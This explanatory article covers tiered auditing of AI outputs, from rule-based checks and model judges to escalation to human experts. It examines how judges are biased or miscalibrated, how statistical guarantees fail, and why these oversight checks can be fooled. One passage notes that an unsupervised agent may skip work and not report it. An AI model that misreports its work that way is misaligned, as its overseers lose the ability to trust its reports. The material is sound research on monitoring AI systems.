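# Tiered escalation from automated checks to human experts in AI auditing

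## What automated checks and model judges can settle

An AI audit checks the output of an AI system for errors. Each item to be checked is a case, such as an answer, a claim, a company filing or a reasoning trace (the written steps a model produces on the way to its answer). A tiered audit starts with cheap rule-based checks and model judges, which are language models that give a verdict on a case. It escalates the cases they cannot settle to human experts, who are slower and more expensive. Each of these levels of review is a tier.

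A rule-based check is a program that takes a case and a specification and returns pass or fail, always giving the same result for the same input. TRUST, a framework for auditing the reasoning traces of language models (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), devotes one of its three tiers to such checks, using code interpreters, proof checkers, computer algebra systems and programs that test data formats. How much an auditor can learn from a pass depends on what the program had available to compare.

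| Check | What goes in | What a pass establishes | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | An expression and the value the case gives for it | The two are equal | Whether this was the right sum to do |
| Unit test | Code, chosen inputs, expected outputs | The code gives those outputs on those inputs | All other inputs |
| Schema | A structured record and a list of required fields and types | Every field is there and has the right type | Whether the values are true |
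| Exact quotation | A quoted string and its source document | The words occur in the document | Whether they support the claim |
| Proof checking | A formal statement and a proof | The conclusion follows from the hypotheses | Whether the formal statement means what the informal one meant |

In Huang and colleagues' plan for legal work, a program checks whether a cited case exists, a model judge decides whether the argument follows from that case, and a person reviews passages that may be privileged.

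Passing every arithmetic check does not show that a solution is correct. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the same framework, splits a model's solution to a school-election problem into segments for separate review and routes seven equations to the rule-based tier, including 3/4 × 60 = 45, 30 − 5 = 25 and 45 − 35 = 10. All seven are true, but the solution subtracts five pupils from the remaining 30 and never counts them for anyone. Whether that is right depends on the wording of the problem, which the arithmetic checks do not take into account.

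Huang and colleagues give this tier an error rate of zero, but the 2025 paper assumes it and the 2026 paper has it hold "by construction", so neither figure is a measurement. Zero is a fair error rate for the calculation itself, but it doesn't cover whether somebody chose the right thing to calculate. Huang and colleagues give an example themselves, in which a patient with atrial fibrillation should get a stroke-risk score of 2. Two reasoning traces arrive at 2, but one of them confuses the patient's age with his weight and a blood value, skips a scoring rule, merges two others, and infers high blood pressure from the blood value although the clinical note states it outright. A program that compares the final score with the correct one passes both traces.

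### When the proof is right and the statement is wrong

Proof checking should be the best case for the automated tier. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a small program verifies every inference, and a flawed proof does not compile. The weak point is the theorem statement, which may not match the original mathematics. In autoformalization, models translate ordinary mathematics into a proof assistant's language. A model can flip a sign, shrink a domain or add hypotheses that contradict each other, and still produce a provable statement.

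Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, encountered this problem while translating the NIST Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, a standard reference work, into Lean. One entry concerns the zeros of the Fresnel integral, a function used in optics. The source lists the zeros in one quadrant of the complex plane by increasing absolute value, but the Lean version ordered them by increasing real part. That ordering is impossible because the quadrant contains zeros with arbitrarily small real parts, so none can come first. The hypotheses therefore contradict each other, which means any conclusion can be proved from them. The proof compiled, and the model judges accepted the translation as faithful.

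Their remedy is another rule-based check, a program that replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and tries to compile the same proof. If it still compiles, the proof never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the hypotheses are contradictory. This check caught the Fresnel entry, which every other method in the comparison missed. But the check was built because a review of the proof had already exposed that entry, so the result is less impressive than it sounds.

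A second program evaluates both sides of a formula at sample points. On a separate benchmark, it flagged a false bound on Taylor polynomials. The bound was supposed to hold with one constant C for every degree, but for e^z and degree 1 it requires |z| ≤ C|z|². C must then be at least 1/|z|, which grows without limit as z approaches zero. The Lean statement translated the informal source faithfully, but the source was wrong, so a judge that only compares the two would find no mismatch.

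These programs also have gaps. Sampling cannot handle definitions, limits or infinite sums, and it easily misses a domain that is too narrow. The placeholder check needs a finished proof. On one collection of research mathematics, the numerical program, though deterministic, raised four false alarms, which Mei and Douglas trace to errors in how they had connected it to that project's definitions.

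In their library, proving is well ahead of checking that the proved statements are faithful to the source. Of 8,833 numbered equations in the reference work, the pipeline has stated 1,326 in Lean. It has complete proofs for 1,142 of those statements and confirmation that 641 are faithful. At least 501 statements therefore have a proof that compiles but no confirmation that they match the original equations.

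Auditor agents filter the statements that failed a check before a human expert sees them. They repair simple faults such as a wrong convention, and every repaired statement goes through the checks again. The expert chooses between competing definitions and deals with misprints in the source and conditions it implies but doesn't list. Only a person may approve a statement that has failed the checks, and Mei and Douglas reserve this for rare cases such as a misprint. They also want people at every stage because an agent left alone may get stuck on one problem, or skip work and not report it.

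### How a model judge reaches a verdict

A model judge needs no formal specification. It takes a prompt containing the question, the answer and some instructions, and outputs a score or a verdict. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical procedure for cases where a correct reference answer exists. The judge is given the question, the reference and the answer under review, and it outputs 0 for no match, 2 for a partial match or 4 for an exact one. It then scores the answer again using a second prompt that presents the material in a different order. The final score is the average of the two scores, divided by 4.

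The second prompt is used because judges tend to favour an answer for its position in the prompt. Averaging the two scores reduces this bias but also hides it, since a 0 and a 4 give the same 0.5 as two verdicts of "partial". A pipeline that kept both scores would have a simple sign that the judge is unsure, which is useful for deciding what to escalate.

Huang and colleagues name two further biases from earlier research, a preference for longer answers and one for answers from the judge's own model family. The 2025 paper tries to measure the family bias by having two models judge their own and each other's reasoning traces on 200 questions. The bias score is the rate at which a judge approved its own traces minus the rate at which it approved the other's. GPT-OSS-20B scored +44.4 and the much smaller DeepSeek-R1-1.5B scored −11.3.

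Both judges approved more of GPT-OSS-20B's traces. This could mean that one model judges its own traces too leniently and the other too harshly, but an unbiased judge would also approve more of GPT-OSS-20B's traces if they were better. To show bias, the scores would need to be corrected for how many traces were sound. In the same experiment, the full system reached only 34.1% accuracy, while GPT-OSS-20B judging alone reached 60.9%.

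### Agreement with people

To find out how good a judge is, one compares it with human annotators, and raw agreement is a bad yardstick for this. Suppose two reviewers each approve 90 of 100 cases. If they approved at random they would still agree on about 82, since 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

where P_o is the observed agreement and P_e the agreement expected by chance. If the two reviewers agree on 86 cases, kappa is 0.04 / 0.18, or about 0.22. An agreement of 86% turns out to be not much better than luck. In an audit most cases are usually fine, so this is the normal situation.

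Han and colleagues tested 54 models as judges on 1,994 answers to questions about documents. Each answer came with a reference answer and scores from three human annotators. The average kappa between pairs of annotators was 0.801. The first of two tests required a correlation of at least 0.80 between a model's scores and the average human score, and 36 models passed. A judge that is consistently too harsh can still correlate almost perfectly with human scores, so the second test puts the model in a group with the three annotators and measures how many standard deviations its average kappa lies from the annotators' average.

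Twenty-seven models made the top group. Of these, 23 fell within one standard deviation of the human average, and the other four agreed with the annotators more than the annotators agreed with each other. The best kappa was 0.813. A model's size and age made little difference. Llama 3 70B had the highest correlation, at 0.880, and the newer GPT-5-chat only just passed, with 0.809.

The number 27 depends partly on the cut-off. The top group shrinks to 18 models at half a standard deviation and grows to 33 at 1.96, and the standard deviation itself comes from only three pairs of people. A larger worry for auditing is that these judges had to decide whether two texts match, while an auditor of a reasoning trace usually has no reference answer and must work out whether a step is sound. Han and colleagues cite JudgeBench, a test with hard pairs of answers in reasoning, mathematics and coding,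 on which many strong judges did only slightly better than chance. Kappa also measures agreement with people, including agreement on their mistakes, so a kappa of 0.8 does not mean that a judge is right 80% of the time.

### The assumed 5% and the measured 72.4%

TRUST needs an actual error rate for its model judges, and both papers use a 5% chance that one model's vote on one segment is wrong. In the 2025 paper, this figure is a parameter chosen for the calculations. In the 2026 paper, Huang and colleagues call it empirical for "standard reasoning tasks" but give no measurement alongside it.

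The judges' error rate matters a lot because a verdict stands only when a quorum, a required number of reviewers, agrees on it. With three judges, a two-thirds quorum and independent errors, about 0.7% of segments lack enough correct votes if each judge is wrong 5% of the time. If each judge is wrong about a third of the time, the share is roughly a quarter.

The measurements come from 200 samples of MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, in a version with labels on individual reasoning steps. Huang and colleagues report 72.4% accuracy for the whole system, 68.7% for a simple majority vote among models and 67.7% for the best single model, DeepSeek-R1-8B. Whether these results contradict the 5% figure depends on the unit being scored. If a verdict counted as right only when every segment of a trace was right, a judge with 5% error per segment would score about 70% on traces of seven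 segments, and the figures would be consistent.

The reported accuracies are probably shares of segments judged correctly, like the assumed 5% error rate, rather than shares of traces. If they were shares of traces, 72.4% of 200 would be 144.8, which is not a whole number. Better evidence comes from a stress test in which Huang and colleagues flipped up to 20% of the segment-level votes. If accuracy is the share of correct votes, flipping a fraction c of them changes an accuracy of a to a(1 − c) + (1 − a)c. With 20% flipped, this formula predicts that the best single model falls from 67.7% to 60.6%, and the reported value is 60.5%. Requiring a unanimous vote gave an accuracy of 45.6% before any votes were flipped. Because that is below 50%, the formula predicts that flipping votes should raise it, to 47.4%, which matches the reported value. On this inference, the best single judge was wrong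 on 32% of segments, more than six times the assumed rate. The judges were small open models and the questions were hard, so better judges should come closer to 5%, but this experiment does not support the assumption.

In the stress test, TRUST loses 9.0 points at 20% corruption, while the best single model loses 7.2, so TRUST's lead over that model narrows from 4.7 points to 2.9. Its designers nevertheless write that TRUST degrades more gracefully than the alternatives and that its lead widens with corruption. If the quorum had outvoted its corrupted members, TRUST should have lost fewer points.

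Voting improved accuracy only slightly, even without corruption. Three judges who are each right 67% of the time and err independently would reach about 75% by majority vote. The actual majority vote reached 68.7%, one point above the best single judge, probably because the models tend to fail on the same segments. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes independent errors and recommend drawing judges from different model families.

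Stronger judges do better, but they do not reach 5% either. Mei and Douglas gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 one pair of informal and Lean statements at a time and compared each verdict with the existing label. Their main measure is the share of incorrect statements among those a judge accepts. If a person reviews every statement the judge does not accept, this share is the selective risk, which is the error rate among the cases that the automated tiers decide. The share of incorrect statements missed is calculated here from their counts.

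| Test set (correct / incorrect) | Method | Incorrect among accepted | Incorrect statements missed | Correct statements flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special functions (182 / 289) | GPT-5.5 | 15.7% | 9.7% | 17.6% |
| | Opus 4.6 | 31.0% | 24.9% | 12.1% |
| | Judges plus mechanical checks | 4.8% | 1.7% | 45.1% |
| Beyond Compilation, graduate level (245 / 106) | GPT-5.5 | 4.4% | 9.4% | 11.4% |
| | Opus 4.6 | 9.2% | 22.6% | 3.3% |
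| | Judges plus mechanical checks | 1.9% | 2.8% | 38.4% |
| ProofNet, undergraduate level (163 / 204) | GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 12.7% | 8.0% |
| | Opus 4.6 | 21.4% | 21.6% | 0.6% |
| | Judges plus mechanical checks | 9.2% | 6.9% | 14.7% |

GPT-5.5's selective risk is more than three times as high on the special functions as on the graduate-level set, although the model misses nearly the same share of errors on both. The risk is higher because the special functions had a larger share of errors to begin with. Selective risk measured on one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to the risk in a queue with a different share of bad cases, even if the judge performs just as well there.

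GPT-5.5 disagreed with the labels on 11% to 13% of statements and Opus 4.6 on 9% to 20%, counting both kinds of mistake. Some of the apparent false alarms were justified, because expert review found 61 defective statements among those that the graduate-level set lists as correct. Judging sixteen pairs in one prompt was more convenient, but it raised GPT-5.5's selective risk on the special functions from 15.7% to 22.2%.

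Adding the mechanical checks and a second model's back-translation into English lowered the selective risk on all three sets. Results on the special-function set somewhat overstate the method's performance, because Mei and Douglas built the set themselves and modelled its planted errors on mistakes from their own project. The combined method also produced many more flags, including on 82 of the 182 correct statements in that set. Mei and Douglas find this acceptable because auditor agents can deal with many of the false alarms before an expert has to look at them.

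## How the system decides which cases to escalate

A pipeline can choose cases for human experts by their content, the harm an error would do, disagreement between judges, or a judge's confidence. TRUST routes by content. Huang and colleagues split a reasoning trace into segments and annotate each one with its difficulty and the kind of material it contains. These annotations determine whether a program, a model judge or a person reviews the segment. This method takes few resources and is easy to explain. But the assignment happens before any auditor votes, so nothing an auditor notices can change it. A wrong annotation sends the segment to a reviewer that cannot find the fault, as may have happened with the equations in the school-election problem.

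When some errors are much worse than others, a system can escalate cases according to their stakes. Huang and colleagues come close to this in their 2026 plans for medicine and law, where a clinical expert makes the final check on complex clinical cases and a person reviews possibly privileged passages before disclosure. Nobody can take back a privileged document once the other side has read it, so human review makes sense however confident the automated judge is. But knowing the stakes does not help to find the errors. People have to review the whole high-stakes category, including its many sound cases, and they never see errors outside it.

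Disagreement between judges is a better clue, since it depends on the verdicts. The auditor runs two judges, or one judge with two prompts, and escalates the case when the verdicts differ. This catches errors that only one of them makes. It misses errors that both make, and the models in TRUST's experiment probably failed on the same segments. Two verdicts either match or don't, so the auditor has nothing to adjust and must accept whatever selective risk and human share (the fraction of cases that at least one person reviews) result. With a confidence score, the auditor escalates every case below a threshold and can move that threshold until the error rate is acceptable, which is why the work on guarantees relies on such scores.

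### Calibration and ranking

The simplest confidence score is stated confidence, where the auditor prompts the judge to give a number along with its verdict. Answer probability uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to each possible next word. If the judge assigns 0.93 to "A" and 0.07 to "B" just before it writes its verdict, its confidence in A is 0.93. Auditors can only use this score if they have access to the probabilities, which some commercial services do not provide. With repeated sampling, the auditor runs the judge several times, with some randomness or with different prompts, and uses the share of runs that reach the same verdict as the confidence score.

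A confidence score can be good in two separate ways. Calibration is how closely the stated confidence matches the actual rate of being right. Expected calibration error measures this by grouping verdicts by confidence, taking the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of correct verdicts, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size. Ranking is whether wrong verdicts get lower confidence than right ones. Its usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

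If a judge is right 87% of the time and its confidence score is always 87%, its calibration error is zero but its AUROC is 0.5. The score is useless for escalation because no threshold separates the correct verdicts from the wrong ones.

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) reports a similar result for Llama-3.1-70B, which chose the better of two answers in RewardBench, a collection of human preferences. The model's stated confidence had the lowest calibration error of the four measures compared, 0.059, but an AUROC of only 0.485. Answer probability had a higher error, 0.092, and a higher AUROC, 0.752. Across four judges and three test sets, the AUROC of stated confidence stayed between 0.450 and 0.502.

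For escalation, how well a score ranks cases matters more than how well it is calibrated. If a judge reports 0.99 on cases where it is right 85% of the time, an auditor with some labelled cases can measure the gap and rescale the scores to correct it. Rescaling leaves the cases in the same order, so it doesn't help when the score ranks them badly.

Bias towards an answer's position can also give a wrong verdict a very high probability. Badshah and colleagues therefore run the judge with both orders and average the probabilities for the same answer. If answer A gets 0.95 when it comes first and 0.25 when it comes second, the average is 0.60, which is close to undecided. This average had a higher AUROC than checking whether the two verdicts match in all twelve combinations of judge and test set, as one would expect if votes discard information that probabilities keep. The method needs a pair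 of answers, because a judge that passes or fails a single reasoning trace has no order to swap. Badshah and colleagues leave that kind of judging to future work.

### From a score to a guarantee

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, used confidence scores to guarantee a minimum rate of agreement with people. Their judges choose the better of two answers, and a verdict counts as right if it matches the human preference, or the majority preference where several people labelled the case. The user sets α, the tolerated rate of disagreement with people, and δ, the tolerated chance that an unlucky calibration set (the human-labelled cases used to choose the threshold) leads to a bad threshold. The method then guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the judge agrees with people on at least 1 − α of the cases it decides.

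The system first measures the judge model's confidence with a method that Jung and colleagues call simulated annotators. The prompt contains a few examples of one annotator's past choices, and the judge predicts how that annotator would decide the new case. The auditor repeats this with examples from five annotators and averages the probabilities the judge gives each answer. If the five runs give answer A probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the confidence in A is 0.70. The table gives the results for GPT-4-turbo on AlpacaEval, a set of answers to general instructions, and TL;DR, a set of summary pairs.

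| Confidence measure | AlpacaEval: calibration error | AlpacaEval: AUROC | TL;DR: calibration error | TL;DR: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.217 | 0.642 | 0.196 | 0.731 |
| Stated confidence | 0.215 | 0.550 | 0.194 | 0.548 |
| Five runs, examples with random labels | 0.113 | 0.705 | 0.079 | 0.734 |
| Simulated annotators | 0.095 | 0.723 | 0.039 | 0.755 |

On AlpacaEval the calibration error fell from 0.217 to 0.095. The row with random labels is a control in which coin flips replaced the annotators' choices in the judge's examples. The control reduced the error to 0.113, about 85% of the whole improvement. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from running the judge several times with worked examples rather than from simulating anyone's preferences. This helps auditors, since few organisations keep records of how each reviewer decided past cases. The ranking remains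 mediocre, with an AUROC of 0.723, which means that a wrong verdict outranks a right one in roughly 28% of pairs.

More elaborate sampling did not help. Jung and colleagues also had Mistral-7B write out its reasoning 20 times per case and measured how much the meaning varied. This gave an AUROC of 0.572 on AlpacaEval, against 0.632 for simulated annotators, and the two methods were nearly equal on TL;DR. The order-swapping average has since outperformed simulated annotators with only two runs. Badshah and colleagues tested both with Qwen2.5-14B on MT-Bench, a test of chat assistants, and measured an AUROC of 0.777 for the order-swapping average and 0.600 for simulated annotators.

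The next step is to find out how far one can trust the judge above a given threshold λ. Take the calibration set and keep the cases where the judge's confidence is at least λ. Call their number n, and let k be the number on which the judge disagrees with the human label. The ratio k/n estimates the disagreement rate, but the sample may have been lucky. Jung and colleagues therefore use an exact upper bound from the binomial distribution:

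R⁺(λ) = the largest R for which P(Bin(n, R) ≤ k) ≥ δ

R⁺ is the highest true disagreement rate that would produce k or fewer disagreements with probability at least δ. The threshold passes if R⁺ is at most α.

The formula becomes simple when there are no disagreements. A judge with a true disagreement rate of R gets through n cases without one with probability (1 − R)ⁿ. To certify a rate below 10% at 90% confidence, one needs 0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.1. Dividing the logarithms, ln 0.1 / ln 0.9 = 21.9, which means 22 cases. To certify a rate below 1% at 95% confidence, one needs 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, and ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1, which means 299 cases. Each disagreement raises the requirement:

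| Disagreements found | Cases needed for under 10%, at 90% confidence | Cases needed for under 1%, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 299 |
| 1 | 38 | 473 |
| 2 | 52 | 628 |

These numbers count only the cases above the threshold, so if a judge's confidence exceeds the threshold in only half of its cases, the calibration set must be twice as large. The safety margin shrinks as the sample grows. With 52 cases, the 10% target allows two disagreements, or 4%, and with 275 cases it allows 20, or 7%.

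An auditor will want to try many thresholds and keep the most lenient one that passes. A bad threshold can pass its test by luck, and the more thresholds the auditor tries, the more likely this becomes. Jung and colleagues handle this by fixing the order of the tests. They start with a strict threshold such as 0.999, lower it step by step, stop at the first failure and keep the last threshold that passed. The procedure can end on a bad threshold only if the first bad one it tests passes, which happens with probability at most δ. The overall risk is therefore at most δ however many thresholds are on the list. When α and δ are both 10%, the strictest threshold needs at least 22 labelled cases above it. With fewer, the first test fails even if the judge and the people agree on every case.

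The last step chains three judges. Mistral-7B goes first, GPT-3.5-turbo gets the cases where Mistral-7B's confidence is below its threshold, and GPT-4-turbo gets what remains. Jung and colleagues set the first threshold on the whole calibration set, drop the cases that the first judge would decide, set the second threshold on the rest, and repeat for the third judge. Each judge gets a third of δ, so the chance that at least one threshold is bad is at most δ. The chain's disagreement rate is a weighted average of the judges' rates, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. Splitting δ means that each judge needs more calibration cases. With δ at 3.3%, a judge needs 33 cases without a disagreement to certify a 10% target, compared with 22 for a single judge with the full δ.

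In an audit, the cases that the last judge leaves undecided would go to a person. Jung and colleagues set them aside, so their experiments test the choice of cases to escalate but not the escalation itself. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) also leaves human review out of its experiments, but it adds a cheaper step before human review. An unsure judge first searches the web and tries again, and the system flags the case for a person only if the judge is still unsure.

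Jung and colleagues tested the procedure on TL;DR with a 90% target, δ at 10% and 500 calibration cases, repeating it on 1,000 random splits of the data. The judges reached the target in 90.8% of runs, just above the guaranteed 90%. GPT-4-turbo with a threshold of 0.9, which would be right if its confidence were accurate, reached it in only 42.0%. Tuning that threshold on the calibration set without a safety margin raised the figure only to 47.5%, because a threshold that only just meets the target on one sample will miss it on about half of all others. On ChatArena, which contains real conversations with chatbots, the procedure met an 85% target in 91.0% of runs, compared with 0.1% when the threshold was set assuming the confidence scores were accurate. A pipeline can easily meet such a guarantee by escalating nearly everything, so the success rate alone does not show that it is useful.

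### Re-tests with newer judges

All three of these judges are now several generations old. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, using two chains that end in GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from 2025. They used four datasets, an 85% target, and again 500 calibration cases and a δ of 10%. With simulated annotators, the guarantee held in 37.0% to 90.8% of runs, reaching the promised 90% in only two of the eight combinations of chain and dataset. Taking GPT-4's confidence at face value was still much worse, with success rates from 0% to 36.1%.

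Jin and colleagues blame the missed targets on confidence scores that do not rise steadily with human agreement, because they think the guarantee assumes a steady rise. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If the scores rank cases poorly, the procedure stops early and sends more cases to people, but the chance of passing a bad threshold is still at most δ. On HH-RLHF, a collection of preferences about helpful and harmless answers, thresholds based on answer probability met the target in none of the 1,000 runs. A working binomial test on random splits of one dataset would be very unlikely to produce that result, even allowing for noise in the test cases. Something else in the experiment may be responsible, perhaps a difference between the calibration and test cases. Until someone finds the cause, an auditor should try a new threshold on a fresh batch of human-labelled cases before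 relying on the promised rate.

Their own remedy is to train a small neural network on labelled examples to rank the judge's right verdicts above its wrong ones. It improved the success rate in all eight combinations, to between 42.8% and 94.8%, but again only two reached 90%.

Ranking cases by a judge's confidence works less well when the judge has more options to choose from. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a stricter confidence threshold gave lower agreement with people than a more lenient one, on a scale where 0 is perfect order and 0.5 is random. For Qwen2.5-72B on TL;DR, this rose from 0.14 with five candidate summaries to 0.34 with twenty. The probabilities must add up to one, so with twenty options even a clear favourite may get a low number. A judge that only passes or fails a case avoids this problem. For judges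 with many options, the paper proposes narrowing them to a shortlist that probably contains the human choice, then letting the judge pick from it only if it is confident. The guarantees for the two stages multiply, so 90% for each gives 81% overall. This also assumes that confident verdicts are no more likely than others to come from a shortlist that omits the human choice.

### Guarantees that promise something else

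SCOPE also sets a threshold from labelled cases, but it guarantees an error rate below α only on average over all possible calibration sets. Its rule is looser than the binomial bound because it allows up to αn − 1 errors above the threshold. With a 10% target and no errors, ten cases are enough, while the binomial bound requires 22. In Badshah and colleagues' tests at that target, the average error rate was between 9.7% and 9.9%, so close to the limit that many of the individual thresholds must have exceeded it. The binomial bound's stricter guarantee is more useful to an auditor who calibrates once and then uses that threshold for months.

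*Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) instead limits errors as a share of a whole closed batch of cases, such as a year's filings. Experts label a random sample from the batch. The method uses that sample to compute an upper bound on the share of the batch that would be mislabelled if the AI model labelled every case below a given level of uncertainty. It raises that level until the bound reaches the target, and experts label the remaining cases. Because the sample comes from the batch itself, the method needs no assumption about where the cases came from. It also doesn't need to test thresholds in a special order, because letting the model label more cases can't reduce the total number of errors.

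The guarantee covers the whole batch, including the cases that experts labelled, and this can hide a high selective risk. Candès and colleagues had GPT-4o label the political leaning of news articles. One rule they compared accepts GPT-4o's label whenever its stated uncertainty is below 10%. GPT-4o then labels 17.76% of the articles, and 2.95% of all articles end up with a wrong label, which is under the 5% target. Expert labels count as correct, so all the errors are among GPT-4o's labels. The selective risk is therefore 2.95 / 17.76, or 16.6%, even though GPT-4o stated more than 90% confidence in each of these labels. This may be fine for building a dataset, but someone who relies on a single cleared case in an audit faces the 16.6% risk of error.

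The same fixed cut-off missed the 5% target on the two other text collections, with total errors of 10.1% for attitudes to global warming and 7.1% for misinformation. Evidently, a cut-off that works on one kind of text can't be relied on for another. Thresholds from the expert-labelled sample kept the total error below 4.6% in at least 95% of runs on all three collections.

### What breaks the guarantee

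The guarantees in *Trust or Escalate* and SCOPE assume that future cases and the calibration set can be treated as random draws from one pool. Jung and colleagues tested a change of inputs by calibrating on answers from one group of chatbots and testing on answers from another. The guarantee held in at least 90.7% of runs at every target from 70% to 90%. This change was mild because the users and their questions stayed the same. An audit can face much larger changes when the audited model is updated or a new group of customers arrives. Even a different share of bad cases can break the guarantee, as GPT-5.5's selective risk on the Lean statements showed. *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review* (2026) allows for arbitrary changes by sending randomly chosen cases to experts for as long as the system runs. However, it guarantees only a long-run error rate, so errors can be more frequent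 for a while right after a change.

A guarantee over all accepted cases can also hold when the judge is wrong about every case of one kind. Suppose the target error rate is 10%, and 5% of the accepted cases are of a rare kind that the judge always gets wrong. The judge still meets the target overall if it errs on no more than about 5% of the rest. To certify the rare kind separately, an auditor needs 22 labelled cases of it with no disagreements, and finding that many means labelling about 440 accepted cases.

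Candès and colleagues describe an extreme version, in which a model is confident but always wrong on one group and unsure but always right on another. Their method would keep the total error within the target, but the experts would spend their time on the group that needed no help. Rescaling the confidence separately for each group corrects this, because it changes the order of the cases. For the news articles, they formed five groups by the political leaning of the source and adjusted GPT-4o's uncertainty in each to match its actual error rate. The share of articles that needed no expert rose from 13.7% to 16.7%. But somebody has to identify the groups first, and the guarantee still covers only the total error.

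All of these methods treat human labels as correct. If 2% of the labels in a calibration set are wrong, a perfect judge will disagree with the labels on 2% of cases, and no amount of labelling will certify a disagreement rate below 1%. In their calculations for TRUST, Huang and colleagues assume that a human auditor is wrong on 30% of segments. If the calibration labels came from single reviewers with that error rate, the pipeline could not meet even a 10% target and would escalate everything.

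Errors that people and model judges share are more dangerous, because they count as successes. Jung and colleagues give an example with two answers to the question of who Nikola Tesla was. The short answer correctly calls him a great electrical engineer, while the longer one refers to him as a woman throughout. Mistral-7B chose the longer answer with enough confidence to decide the case without escalation. Every human annotator also preferred that answer, so the verdict was recorded as correct. The annotators had instructions to consider truthfulness along with helpfulness and harmlessness. An audit of factual accuracy would need a calibration set labeled by people who check the facts.

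Jung and colleagues also collected three to five opinions on each of 600 ChatArena cases. On average, 90% of annotators sided with the majority when the judges had reached a verdict, and 82% when the judges had abstained. The confidence score therefore seems to pick up real difficulty rather than a superficial feature such as the length of the answers. But this also means that escalation sends human reviewers the cases on which people are most likely to disagree.

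## How many cases reach a person

TRUST's design assigns 5–10% of segments to people, 60–70% to programs and the rest to model judges. Huang and colleagues call these volumes typical but do not report counting them in an actual run. In a pipeline with a confidence threshold, the error target, the judge and the mix of cases determine the human share, and its minimum can be calculated.

Suppose the judge would be wrong on a fraction e of all cases, and the auditor tolerates a selective risk of α. At best, the confidence score ranks the cases perfectly and every escalated case is one that the judge got wrong. Escalating a fraction h then leaves e − h errors among 1 − h cases:

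(e − h) / (1 − h) ≤ α, and therefore h ≥ (e − α) / (1 − α)

If a judge is wrong on 20% of cases and the target is a 5% error rate on the cases it decides itself, it has to escalate at least 15/95 of all cases, or 15.8%. The actual share is higher, often by a lot, because escalating by confidence score also sends on many correct verdicts. The table compares this minimum with the share of cases that the three-judge chain in *Trust or Escalate* left undecided. The minimum is calculated here from GPT-4-turbo's agreement with people when it judges every case.

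| Cases | Target agreement | GPT-4-turbo on all cases | Minimum share | Share left undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatArena, chatbot answers | 80% | 78.5% | 1.9% | 20.9% |
| ChatArena, chatbot answers | 85% | 78.5% | 7.6% | 36.8% |
| TL;DR, summaries | 90% | 78.8% | 12.4% | 44.3% |
| Auto-J, a benchmark for judges that allows ties | 80% | 63.2% | 21.0% | 57.4% |

The last column shows the share of cases that would reach people if they took the ones Jung and colleagues' chain leaves undecided. At the same 80% target, that share is nearly three times as high on Auto-J as on ChatArena, because Auto-J is much harder for the judges.

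The share also rises quickly as the target gets stricter. When Jung and colleagues calibrated on one group of chatbots and tested on another, the chain decided every case at a 70% target. It left 8.6% undecided at 75%, 27.9% at 80%, 44.6% at 85% and 68.2% at 90%.

A weaker judge can meet the same target by deciding fewer cases. At an 80% target on ChatArena, a chain with GPT-4-turbo left 22.4% of cases undecided when each judge ran once per case, and a chain of three cheaper models left 31.7%. The gap is wider on the summaries, where Jung and colleagues also tuned a threshold for each judge alone, without a safety margin. At a 90% target, GPT-4-turbo alone left 42.3% undecided and Mistral-7B alone left 94.4%. Running the judges more often hardly helps. At an 85% target on ChatArena, going from one simulated annotator to five lowered the undecided share from 39.1% to 36.8%.

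The same minimum applies to TRUST, since it holds for any way of choosing cases. TRUST's best single judge was wrong on about 32% of segments, as inferred earlier from the stress test. With a 5% target, at least 28% of the segments that need judgement would have to go to people. If programs settle 60–70% of all segments, that is 8.5–11.4% of the total. TRUST's assumed 5–10% is therefore roughly the minimum for this judge with a perfect confidence score, and none of the scores tested so far comes close to perfect. A better judge would make the assumption more plausible, but the figure would still need to be measured.

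### From segments to whole traces

A second problem with the 5–10% is that it counts segments, while clients submit whole reasoning traces. A trace needs a person if any one of its segments does. If each of n segments needs a person with probability p, independently of the others, the share of traces that need one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With ten segments and p = 5%, this is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. With p = 10% it is 65%.

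| Segments per trace | 1% of segments need a person | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% of traces | 22.6% | 41.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 40.1% | 65.1% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 64.2% | 87.8% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 92.3% | 99.5% |

Huang and colleagues also write that about 90% of cases need only programs and model judges. They seem to mean whole traces, because they give the figure with the time it takes to audit a trace. For 90% of ten-segment traces to need no human review, only about 1% of segments could go to people, a tenth to a fifth of the planned share.

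Difficult segments probably do tend to occur in the same traces, but this clustering would have to be extreme to reconcile the two figures. If a tenth of the traces contain all the segments that need a person, and those segments are 10% of the total, then people review every segment in those traces. At 5%, they review half the segments in those traces. Such clustering might happen if TRUST sent whole medical or legal traces to experts, but its rules assign segments one at a time.

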